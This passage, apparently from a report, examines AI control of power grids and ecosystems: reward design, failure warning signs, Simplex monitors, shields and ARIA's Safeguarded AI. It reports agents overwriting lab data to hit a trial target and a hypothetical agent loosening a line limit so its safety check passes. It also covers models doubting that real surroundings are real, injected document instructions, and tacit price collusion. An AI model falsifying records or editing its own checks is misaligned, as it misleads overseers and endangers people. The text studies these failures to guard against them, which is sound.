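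The proposal is speculative, and Cantrell, Martin and Ellis themselves raise technical and ethical questions about it. The most serious difficulty is choosing how the learning system should measure success. If engineers rewarded it for the number of native species, it might drain a peat bog, because bogs naturally have few species and a meadow could have more. If they rewarded it for removing signs of human influence, it might work against Indigenous people who have shaped the landscape for thousands of years. Whoever chose the measure would still be directing the ecosystem, but in a way that is harder for visitors or neighbours to see.

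The system would also have to learn by trying unfamiliar actions on a forest that may take decades to respond. Tests would be easiest to justify on small, replaceable sites, such as abandoned industrial land.

### Who writes the reward

Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, argue that killer robots distract from a deeper problem, the power of those who design learning systems. Designers choose a system's goal, the options it may consider and the facts it takes into account, and each choice can favour somebody. In one of the paper's examples, a program tries to keep the planet within environmental limits but can choose only among a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and nature protection. It can never recommend a policy that its designers left out, and technology companies may have a financial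 interest in which policies are left out.

The Alberta lakes show how much the goal matters. For the same lake and fish, the best program under the trophy goal closed the fishery for years at a time, when people who fished for food would have caught nothing. Under the steady-catch goal, they could have fished every year. More computing could not determine which group deserved priority.

A reward meant to protect nature can still penalize some losses very lightly. *Pretty Darn Good Control* set the penalty for a near-extinction at 100 divided by the year in which it happened. The penalty was 20 points for a crash in year 5 but only about half a point for one in year 190, equivalent to a few years' catch of one species. This formula may have been convenient for training the program, but a real agency that adopted it would be treating late extinctions as almost harmless.

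Chapman and colleagues also worry that nobody would be responsible when such a system failed. A court usually finds negligence only if the harm was foreseeable. The developer of a learned quota rule could argue that nobody could have foreseen its decisions, and the fisheries agency could argue that it had followed the best available software. Chapman and colleagues recommend involving affected communities in the design, publishing the code and data, and deciding in advance who is legally responsible. They acknowledge that agencies can hide political choices in a handwritten formula too, but outsiders can at least read the formula and ask what it would do in other circumstances.

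### Adaptive management

Ecologists have a partial reply in *adaptive management*, which they have promoted since the 1970s. Managers expect to be wrong, so they treat each decision as a chance to learn and revise their policy as results come in. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated duck hunting this way since 1995. The Service keeps several models of the duck population, compares their predictions with each year's count, and gives more weight to the models that predicted well.

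For example, suppose an agency gives two models equal weight. Model A had put a 30% chance on a count like this year's, and model B had put 10% on it. The new weight for A is:

(0.5 × 30%) / (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%) = 75%

Next year's hunting rules would then rely mainly on model A. Anyone with the counts can repeat this calculation.

But the method can choose only among the models on its list. The duck models do not include climate change, which is beginning to limit their usefulness. Adding detail to a model soon makes the best decision impossible to calculate. On the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, managers spent nearly a decade adjusting the flow from a hydropower dam, but their formal model had just three possible river states and four ways to release water. Reinforcement learning could handle a far more detailed model, which is the strongest case for using it in conservation.

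After all the monitoring on the Tallapoosa, people still disagreed about how to balance fish, recreation and electricity, and more detail would not have settled the argument. Adaptive management can correct a mistaken belief about how many fish a warmer river will support, but managers cannot determine from the data how much electricity to give up for more fish.

As with a climate controller, a program that kept learning in use could change its decisions after officials had approved them. Chapman and colleagues note that managers of high-stakes systems generally prefer not to experiment on them. A fisheries agency could switch off the program's learning and retrain it only at scheduled reviews. At each review, the agency would publish the new quotas next to those the old version would have set, so that fishers and conservation groups could object to a particular change before fishing began.

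## How unsupervised control fails and what the warning signs are

When a controller acts unsupervised, people don't get months to find a mistake, as they do when a fisheries agency publishes next year's quotas. Its owner therefore has to know which measurements would show trouble early. The controller's own score is a poor choice because it can improve while the system it manages gets worse.

### A signal that pushed the wrong way

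One well-documented case of a wrong objective on a working grid involved no AI. It happened at PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. Every two seconds, PJM's software signals some power stations and batteries to produce slightly more or less, to balance supply and demand. From 2012 it sent a slow signal to conventional power stations and a fast one to equipment such as batteries. Because batteries run out, PJM made the fast signal return to zero within about 15 minutes, regardless of what the grid needed.

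PJM paid owners according to how well they followed the signal, so a battery could be paid in full for moving in the wrong direction. PJM (2015) gives an example from the morning of 20 October 2014, when the region was short by 200 to 760 MW. The slow signal was at its maximum, about 210 MW of extra power. Over the same hour, the fast signal went from 286 MW of extra supply to 170 MW less than normal. By then the two signals together were adding only 40 MW.

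According to the US energy regulator FERC's *Order on Contested Settlement* (2020), hundreds of megawatts at times worked against PJM's efforts to balance the grid. PJM first limited how much of the service the fast equipment could provide. In January 2017, more than two years after that October morning, it changed the signal so that balancing came first and batteries recovered their charge when conditions allowed. Battery owners complained that the new signal cut their income and harmed their equipment, and the dispute lasted until 2020.

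PJM's compliance record would not have revealed the problem. Its average balancing score stayed above the mandatory minimum in the year before the change (PJM, 2017), although the limits on fast equipment had probably reduced the harm by then. A better warning sign, which a manager can measure, was the number of minutes each month when the signal and the shortage pointed in opposite directions. An AI rewarded for following the signal would have learned to follow it more closely and done more damage.

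Language-model agents can also write a wrong objective themselves. *COOPA* (2026) describes one that had to assign five workers to five stations on an assembly line. The slowest station determines the line's output, but the agent's first attempt maximized the sum of the workers' speeds. It reported 28, when the best possible output was 5 pieces a minute. A language model reviewing the attempt found the mistake, and the agent corrected it. A grid agent could similarly maximize the total spare capacity of all power lines while one was about to overload.

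An agent that cannot reach its target honestly may change the records instead. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 language models in 40 simulated workplace tasks where a performance target conflicted with a rule. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualified. The agent overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data-entry errors.

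The share of runs with serious violations ranged from 0% for one model to 62.8% for another, and was at least 25% for most models. None of the tasks involved a power grid, and the researchers, who designed them to create this conflict, warn that the rates do not predict how often agents would misbehave in real use. One warning sign the example suggests is a score that reaches its target just after the agent has edited the data behind it.

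### A schedule with no solution

Suppose a town needs 130 MW. Its own generators can supply 20 MW, and the only line into town can safely carry 100 MW, so no schedule can meet the demand without overloading the line. A dispatcher could disconnect 10 MW of customers or ask whoever is responsible for the line to accept a temporary overload.

A language-model agent that writes its own scheduling problem can do something else:

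1. The solver reports that the problem has no solution.
2. The agent changes the line's limit from 100 to 110 MW and tries again.
3. The solver finds a schedule that sends 110 MW down the line.
4. A safety check reads the limit from the altered problem, compares 110 with 110, and approves the schedule.

The real line is now overloaded by 10%, but every record shows a valid schedule. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as using an authority that nobody granted. The paper contrasts it with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which chooses from a fixed set of actions. That controller might also overload the line, but it can't change the limit, so the check would catch the overload.

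Operators can safely exceed a normal limit for a short time if somebody has approved this in advance and somebody tracks how long it lasts. In the example, the agent has no such approval and nobody is tracking the time. If it stores what worked in memory, it may also start from 110 MW the next day. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent's memory could turn into an operating practice that nobody approved, without ever setting off an alarm.

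Zhang and colleagues present these failures as predictions, because the few existing prototypes run on simulators. Some current software already creates the pressure that these failures require. When *ORPilot* (2026), a tool that turns written descriptions into optimization problems, finds that a problem has no solution, it has the language model revise the problem and try again. That makes sense if the model has misread a number, but the paper acknowledges that it is counterproductive if the limits really do conflict, and that the tool should then tell the user and stop.

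The danger also depends on what the agent can edit. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) compares agents that schedule school start times. Some wrote their own code and could alter any part of the problem, while another could use only four prepared tools.

Nobody knows how often an agent on a real grid would relax a limit. In the related field of computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found fairly strong evidence about agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change settings.

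A manager can check for this failure by comparing the limits in each solved problem with a copy that the agent cannot edit. Another warning sign is that the agent stops reporting unsolvable problems. Zhang and colleagues expect such problems to become routine as wind and solar power grow, so an agent that reports none during a difficult week deserves suspicion.

### Controllers that react to one another

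Several controllers can cause a crisis together even if each follows its instructions. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses detailed trading records to study an example from the US stock market on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the shares of 500 large companies. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

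High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first, then began reselling them, often to one another. In 14 seconds during the worst of the crash, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

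This reselling mattered because the first program treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Under its 9% rule, 27,000 trades would let it sell about 2,400 more contracts, although the fast traders had taken only 200 off the market. Meanwhile, the number of waiting buy orders had fallen by 2:45:28 to less than 1% of its level at the start of the day.

The price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price recovered completely within the next 23 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the crash happened because a very large sale met too few willing buyers, and that high-frequency traders made it worse but did not cause it.

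The warning sign is a lot of activity with little net effect. In the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders made 135 trades for each contract they kept. On the PJM grid, one of two control signals added 210 MW while the other removed 170 MW, so equipment moved by 380 MW for a net change of 40 MW. A grid operator cannot copy the exchange's remedy, a five-second pause in trading, because supply and demand must match during those seconds too.

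*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical grid on which AI agents trade electricity for homes and power companies. A forecast might lead some agents to buy, which raises the price. Other agents then buy because the price is rising, and news reports of the rise attract more buyers. A dishonest agent could start such a trend with a few small purchases and then sell to the agents that followed.

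Agents can also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. One raises its price, a competitor finds that matching it is more profitable than undercutting it, and both keep their prices high. Customers would pay more even though the grid was working normally, so the warning sign would be prices that rise when costs do not.

Darius and colleagues describe scenarios and do not estimate how likely they are. The physical version of herding is easy to calculate, however. Imagine a region with 300 MW of surplus power and 100,000 home batteries, each of which can charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts:

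| What the batteries do | Effect of the batteries | Balance of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 MW | 300 MW surplus |
| All charge because the price is low | −500 MW | 200 MW shortage |
| All discharge because the price is high | +500 MW | 800 MW surplus |
| All charge again | −500 MW | 200 MW shortage |

Each battery follows a sensible rule, but together they turn a modest surplus into swings of 1,000 MW. The surplus would have disappeared if 60% of the batteries had charged and the rest had not. An operator could detect this problem early by measuring how many batteries switch between charging and discharging in the same few seconds, before there are enough of them to cause large swings.

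Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility that two agents could promise the same battery to different buyers. The grid would then have less reserve power than its records show. Comparing the total promised with the equipment's actual capacity would reveal this before anyone needed the reserve.

### False readings and misread surroundings

A controller with faulty sensor data can make a decision that would be right only if the data were true. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high, and an automatic system repeatedly pushed it down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the system used only one at a time. On the first flight, their readings differed by about 20 degrees, which should have been a reason not to trust either.

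A closed control loop can hide a sensor error. If a thermostat is set to 20°C and its sensor reads 2°C too low, the heating will run until the room is at 22°C and the display shows 20°C. The error shows up in the heating bill, which is higher than the weather can explain. Engineers should therefore track how much a controller does, as well as whether it appears to hit its target.

Grid operators can also check whether readings fit together. If two lines bring 50 MW and 30 MW into a substation with no generators, customers or storage, about 80 MW should leave it. A reading of 95 MW means at least one meter is wrong. This check catches random faults well, but an attacker might change several readings so that they still add up, so consistent readings are weaker evidence against an attack. Darius and colleagues warn that even a small disruption to a control centre's data could lead to wrong decisions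 and a chain of failures.

False data can also include instructions hidden in documents that a language-model agent reads. An unexplained action soon after the agent reads a new document would be a reason to investigate.

Control can also fail when the controller misinterprets accurate information. Anthropic (2026) reported incidents during security tests in which its models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. Separate copies of one model were much more likely to recognize that the system was real when they saw the same evidence without the earlier context.

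An agent developed on a grid simulator might similarly mistake the real grid for the simulator and take risks that would be harmless in simulation. An early sign would be that a reviewer who comes to the situation fresh disagrees with the agent about basic facts. Machine-learning forecasting models can also misjudge rare conditions without indicating any doubt, as the tests on unprecedented cyclones showed.

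### Why small errors grow

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. These systems have *interactive complexity*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and *tight coupling*, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, with little spare time or capacity to stop it. Unexpected problems can therefore spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

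A simple model shows how strongly coupling matters. Suppose each failure causes an average of *k* further failures before anyone can intervene. If *k* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

Suppose each failure causes an average of *k* further failures. One initial fault then leads to an expected total of 2 failures when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* reaches 1, the failures may continue until there is little left to fail. Real grids are less uniform than this, but the model explains why a small fault that was trivial one year can be disastrous the next if *k* has risen.

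An AI could raise *k* while doing its job well. If it saves money by running lines closer to their limits, each line has less room for electricity from a failed neighbour. This doesn't show until a line fails, but engineers can watch for it in records of minor faults. If 100 initial faults caused 25 more failures last year, *k* was 25/125, or 0.2. If 100 initial faults caused 100 more this year, *k* has risen to 100/200, or 0.5, even if there has been no blackout.

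Al-Refai and colleagues warn that mistakes may also accumulate from step to step inside the controller, as an agent works, and spread to other agents. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without an error.

Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each device adds new interactions. In Spain, for example, the automatic disconnection of customers may have raised a voltage that was already too high. He also saw a conflict in how to organize such systems, because surprises require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and immediate obedience.

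A fast AI controller with a view of the whole grid could plausibly do both for interactions that engineers have included in the simulator. But the accidents Perrow describes come from interactions they haven't thought of.

A more established reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, which all ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. They called these *high-reliability organizations*.

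They attributed this to people in such organizations constantly looking for small signs of trouble. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In an emergency, decisions move from the most senior person to whoever knows most about the problem, which partly resolves Perrow's conflict. People also report their own mistakes. In one often-told case, a sailor admitted losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The commander sent the airborne planes to land elsewhere and later praised the sailor publicly.

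The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the safety record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses and organizations that played down their errors, and concluded that Perrow's theory fit better. A long safe record cannot settle the dispute, because Perrow also expected accidents to be rare. Aircraft carriers also have some slack, since a pilot who misses a landing can usually fly around and try again.

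Neither theory gives much support to letting AI systems act unsupervised. If Perrow is right, adding another powerful controller creates interactions that nobody has foreseen. If the Berkeley researchers are right, reliability depends on people who notice small problems and have the power to stop the work, and unsupervised action removes those people.

### Which failures are new

People cause most of these failures too. On 14 August 2003, alarm software at the Ohio power company FirstEnergy stopped working with no sign that it had failed. The company's operators received phone calls about trouble on the grid, but their screens looked normal and they did not realize how serious it was. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

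| Failure | Under human control | What AI can change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Common; people designed PJM's signal | It may search much harder for ways to raise the score |
| Relaxed limit | Operators sometimes break limits, usually knowingly | It may alter the limit that the safety check uses |
| Interacting controllers | Bank runs and panic buying | Reactions take seconds, and many controllers may react identically |
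| False data | Operators trust faulty instruments | Text in a document may work as a command |
| Misjudged situation | Operators misunderstand an emergency | It may treat a real system as a simulation |

Zhang and colleagues say that seven of the eight failures they predict would not occur in a reinforcement-learning controller whose weights are fixed after training, and that the eighth would occur only partly. This does not make such controllers safer overall, because they deliberately left out failures that both kinds of AI share, and a wrong reward can cause either kind to act wrongly.

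The most important change may be that many controllers could share the same fault. Suppose ten control rooms each have a 10% chance of overlooking a hazard. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on copies of the same model and receive the same information, that chance could be as high as 10%. Human operators who trained from the same manual also share some blind spots, so the chance that they all overlook the hazard lies somewhere in between. A utility that buys a second AI to check the first should therefore find out whether both are built on the same model.

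## Limiting what the system can do

Engineers can get more protection by restricting what a controller can do than by adding a second AI that shares its blind spots, because a restriction works even if nobody knows why the controller went wrong. The simplest restrictions are a few numerical limits stored in a device that the AI cannot alter. The most ambitious is a mathematical proof that the AI will almost never cause harm. A British research programme set out to produce such proofs for systems like power grids.

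### Hard limits

An operating envelope can consist of just two limits, one on the size of an action and one on its speed. Suppose an AI may move a power station's output at most 30 MW away from its schedule, and by no more than 2 MW a minute. If it starts pushing the output the wrong way, the error will be 10 MW after five minutes and can never exceed 30 MW. In general:

largest error = the smaller of (size limit) and (rate limit × time until somebody stops it)

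Limiting how fast the AI can change a power station's output gives people time to react, and limiting the size of the change protects the grid if they don't. Grid operators already keep spare capacity in case a large power station fails, so they could keep a little more to cover the AI's worst error. They also need to limit the total change across all stations, because an AI that could change the output of 100 stations by 30 MW each could otherwise be wrong by 3,000 MW.

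These limits have to be enforced outside the AI, where it can't change them, because an agent that can edit a power line's limit is effectively not bound by it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a written instruction to a language model can't be enforced, and that a penalty during training only discourages an action.

Fixed limits can also be harmful. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, imagines engineers finding in tests that an AI wrongly shuts down a power station when demand is high. They forbid shutdowns above a certain level of demand, and the rule later blocks a shutdown that is necessary because equipment is failing. A good limit often has to depend on the state of the system. Discharging a battery at 30 MW is harmless when it is full but may be reckless when it is nearly empty.

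### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets an unproven controller run a system while a simpler one is ready to take over, and a monitor determines which one is used. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The system keeps the safety of the simpler controller and gains the features of the unproven one (Crenshaw 2008). Google's cooling AI had a similar arrangement, with conventional rules as the fallback controller.

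The difficult part is deciding when to switch from the AI to the fallback controller. For example, an AI might manage a reservoir whose water must never rise above 100 metres, keeping the level high to generate more electricity. The fallback controller opens the flood gates at a steady pace over four hours. Once fully open, the gates lower the level by 1 metre an hour. In the worst flood the engineers expect, the inflow raises the level by 0.5 metres an hour.

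If the fallback takes over during that flood with the gates shut, the water will keep rising for two hours, until the gates are half open and the outflow matches the inflow. The average rise during that time is 0.25 metres an hour, or 0.5 metres in total. The fallback can therefore recover only if it takes over at 99.5 metres or lower. The monitor has to act earlier still, because it checks only once an hour and the gauge may be wrong by 0.1 metres:

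| | Level (metres) |
|---|---|
| Safety limit | 100.0 |
| Highest level from which the fallback can recover | 99.5 |
| After subtracting the possible rise before the next check | 99.0 |
| After subtracting the possible gauge error | 98.9 |

The AI keeps control only while the gauge reads 98.9 metres or less. At 99.2 metres, the monitor takes over even though nothing has gone wrong yet, because it cannot rely on the AI's plan for the next few hours, however good that plan may be. If the monitor checked the level every six minutes instead of every hour, the threshold would rise to 99.35 metres and the AI could use more of the reservoir.

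*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested Simplex on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The AI, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a conventional voltage controller.

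The monitor used a *barrier certificate* instead of a line at 99.5 metres. A barrier certificate is a mathematical function that is negative in every unsafe state and, once positive, stays positive as long as the fallback is in control. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicted the function's value one step ahead and subtracted the largest possible prediction error. If the result was zero or less, the fallback took over. The fallback returned control only when the system seemed likely to stay safe for several more steps, because otherwise the two controllers might have kept switching back and forth.

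To test the timing, Damare and colleagues replaced the AI with a program that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the fallback at an average of 492.1 volts, about three steps before the voltage would have passed the 494.4-volt limit. No person could have intervened in those 10 milliseconds. The safeguard also reduced performance very little. In the simplest version of the microgrid, the AI brought the voltage to its target in an average of 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback, and the monitor never had to intervene.

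The proof relied on a simplified model, whose voltages differed by up to 0.21% from those in a more detailed simulator. The switch happened 0.46% below the limit, which was enough to cover that difference. But a real microgrid could differ from both models. The experiments also did not include a battery that switches between charging and discharging, as real ones do every day.

Simplex depends on its monitor and its fallback. Xia (2026) argues in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that a check that uses the same measurements as the AI is not independent, because one false reading can make both wrong. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that the fallback can be far less capable than the AI, as long as it can keep the system safe. Keeping it safe can still be hard, because a fallback that helps in one emergency can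 make another worse, as the automatic disconnection of customers may have done in Spain. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback against several kinds of emergency.

### Shielding

A *shield* blocks or changes individual actions and leaves the AI in control. Suppose a battery holds 40 megawatt-hours (MWh), and its owner wants to keep 30 MWh for emergencies. The AI asks to discharge it at 60 MW for the next 15 minutes, which would use 15 MWh. The shield reduces this to 40 MW, which uses 10 MWh and leaves the 30 MWh reserve.

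Shielding is less disruptive than a complete handover, but it assumes the AI's remaining actions are still sensible. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two. A shield would correct isolated mistakes, and the fallback would take over if the assumptions behind the AI's approval no longer held, for example because a sensor had failed.

Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the program never tries an action the shield would reject. Dalrymple (2024) writes in *Safeguarded AI* that this makes training faster. But the program gets no experience of what forbidden actions do, so it may behave badly if the shield fails. Damare and colleagues instead let their program try such actions in simulation and deducted 1,000 points each time. Operators should count how often the shield intervenes, because a rising number may mean that conditions no longer resemble those in training.

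### Staged rollout

A manager can also limit an error by limiting how much of the system the AI controls. The Chinese data centre that handed its cooling units to an AI a few at a time did this on a small scale. On a power grid, the stages might be:

1. The AI runs a simulated grid.
2. It receives live data from the real grid but controls nothing, and engineers compare its choices with the operators'.
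3. It controls one small area that neighbouring areas can supply if it fails.
4. It takes on more areas, one at a time.

In a funding call published on its research database, CORDIS, the European Union expects projects to validate AI tools for grid balancing at a demonstration site and on an operational grid, and to scale them up.

Dai and colleagues offer a useful rule for moving to the next stage, which is to extend an AI's autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a response decided in advance, and a particular person responsible for handling problems. For example, the signal might be how often the fallback takes over each week. If it took over more than three times in a week, the AI would go back to needing approval for every action, and the control-room manager would be responsible for making the change.

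Three years without a serious error in one area would show, with 95% confidence, that such errors happen less than once a year on average, if they occur independently. Nine similar areas could provide the same evidence in four months. But some problems appear only at scale. Home batteries that all charge and discharge together can destabilize a grid, while a pilot with 1,000 of them would swing net demand by only 10 MW, which operators might not notice. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence about how large numbers of controllers will interact.

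Ecosystem managers can often start small too, with a single lake or a fenced reserve. Aerosol injection can't be limited to a small area in this way, because particles spread widely once they are in the stratosphere.

### A proof instead of a test

Testing cannot show that an accident is extremely unlikely. Dalrymple notes that nuclear safety standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below one in 10,000 a year. Showing this by observation alone would take about 30,000 years without a failure.

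In 2024 the British research agency ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aimed to replace some of that testing with proof. Dalrymple, its first director, set out the plan:

1. *A world model.* Human experts and AI systems write a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, in a form that people can read and audit.
2. *A safety specification.* They define harm precisely and choose the highest acceptable probability of it. A limit of one in 10,000 a year, for example, is about one in 88 million for each hour.
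3. *A proof.* An AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model. A much simpler program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one, as with a completed sudoku.
4. *Monitoring.* Once the controller is in use, software compares incoming data with the world model. A backup controller takes over in situations where the proof for the main one fails.

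The specification can also compare the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. A grid controller would then be responsible for the blackouts it caused, but not for every blackout that happened while it was running.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, listed real-time power dispatch first among possible applications. It sought problems whose science is well understood, that people can measure in enough detail, and whose outcomes do not depend too heavily on tiny differences in starting conditions. It also sought problems that come in many sizes and already have working controllers for comparison. Power grids largely meet these criteria. The laws of electricity are known, and researchers can start with a few nodes and work up to a whole country.

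An AI with a proven safety bound might also save money. Operators do not know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel power stations ready, and such an AI might need less of this reserve. Dalrymple put the total cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3 billion a year, though any saving would be only part of that.

An ARIA-funded project at the University of Oxford coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, there are too many of these devices for a central computer to dispatch, and grid operators haven't used reinforcement learning instead because it lacks safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that data centres could help steady the grid's frequency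 by limiting the power their chips use. Neither result is a controller with a proven limit on the harm it can cause.

### ARIA changes course

The plan depended on a new non-profit organisation, which would have received £18 million to develop the machine learning. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection process. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the skills the programme needed would soon be available anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected all the applicants.

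ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models and checking proofs, and widened their purpose to include software. Dalrymple said this was because results come faster in software than in physical systems, and because people will need good tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves. His first idea for a demonstration was a firewall with mathematically proven security. It would protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use in place of dedicated wires.

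In 2026, ARIA cancelled the planned second round of funding for the physical applications, though existing projects would finish. According to the *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA had wrongly assumed that companies might not release powerful AI with dangerous uses to the public, so defending against cyberattacks now seemed more urgent. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan for *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree in time on a system of proofs for advanced AI, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

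The programme is due to end in 2027. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack the software. This reverses the 2024 call, which left out verified software on the grounds that the AI community already considered it possible and valuable.

ARIA's reasons don't imply that a proof for a grid controller is impossible, and Ammann still mentions grid balancing as a possible use. In 2024 ARIA hoped that an operator somewhere would rely on such a system in daily work by 2028, but it has since cancelled the funding round meant to lead to that. Grid managers therefore can't count on having a controller of this kind soon.

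### A guarantee is only as good as its model

AI can speed up the search for proofs, but that does not make the model they rely on any more accurate. Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, writes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and the assumptions beneath it, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard. Dalrymple likewise accepts that the guarantee holds only where conditions match the model. A cautious estimate of the total risk is therefore:

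chance of harm ≤ proven bound + chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters

If the proven bound on the risk is 0.01% and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the total risk could be as high as 1.01%. Tightening the bound tenfold, to 0.001%, would reduce the total only to 1.001%.

The proof's need for a reliable world model is a serious problem for anyone who argues that AI should take over because people cannot model these systems. If people cannot model them, they cannot write that world model either. An AI might write a better one, but people would then have to audit a model of something they supposedly cannot understand, and the harder the system is to understand, the less they could rely on the proof to show that delegation is safe.

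The best reply is that a proof can need much less than a full model. The reservoir's monitor needs only a ceiling on how fast water can flow in, not a prediction of the rain, and engineers can set that ceiling cautiously high. ARIA's theory projects had a similar aim. According to *Safeguarded AI*, they would "soundly over approximate" real systems, which means describing everything a system could do, even if the description also includes some things it could not.

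The monitor protects the reservoir only if engineers assume a high enough maximum rate of rise. If a flood raised the water by 0.6 metres an hour instead of 0.5, the reservoir could peak 0.32 metres above its limit. Allowing for 0.8 metres an hour would make the reservoir safe in that flood, but the monitor would have to take over at about 97.8 metres instead of 98.9, leaving the AI 1.1 metres less water for generating electricity. Cautious bounds therefore reduce the benefit of using an AI, especially when that benefit comes from running closer to the limits.

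Giving up some efficiency for safety is often worthwhile on a power grid. Engineers can calculate how much electricity a line will carry after a failure and how much energy a battery has left, so they can set safe bounds that aren't very wasteful. Safe bounds are harder to set for voltage. Many Spanish generators disconnected at settings that did not meet the official requirements, so a proof based on those requirements would have been valid but useless. A cautious model would have to allow for generators that might disconnect earlier than they should, or someone would have to check their settings.

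A cautious bound would be less useful for aerosol injection. Engineers could limit the cooling by capping the amount released each year, but the effect on regional rainfall is much less certain. A specification that required near-certainty that injection would cause no serious drought might forbid every plan, and a looser one would do little to reassure the countries at risk. For climate and ecological modelling, Ammann aims to make the models easier to audit and more useful to decision-makers, and does not propose certified autonomy.

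A model of an ecosystem may leave out a process that nobody has thought of. For example, a model could include every way that lobsters eat whelks and still omit that whelks can eat lobsters. Physical limits can help because they depend less on a model. If a fisheries agency closes a third of a lake to fishing, fish that stay in the closed part are safe from a quota that is too high, whatever caused the mistake. This protection fails if the fish move around the whole lake or people ignore the closure, but the agency can check for both without predicting next year's fish population.

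## Keeping people able to supervise and take over

A fallback controller can keep a grid stable for a while, but people still have to find out what went wrong and decide what to do next. Approval and bounded action depend on people even more, because a person has to notice a bad decision and stop it. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can do this well after years of watching a machine that almost never fails.

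### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The machine does the routine work, while the operator monitors it and takes over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both of these tasks harder.

Taking over requires practice. An experienced plant operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner when an emergency demands more skill than usual. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it, but someone who suddenly has to replace an automatic controller doesn't have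 that time.

Watching is no easier. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice if it fails, and nobody noticed when FirstEnergy's alarm failed in 2003.

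A company may also install a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, then ask the same staff to judge its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The task is easier on a power grid, where operators can check that a plan keeps every line within its limits even if they can't tell whether it is the best plan.

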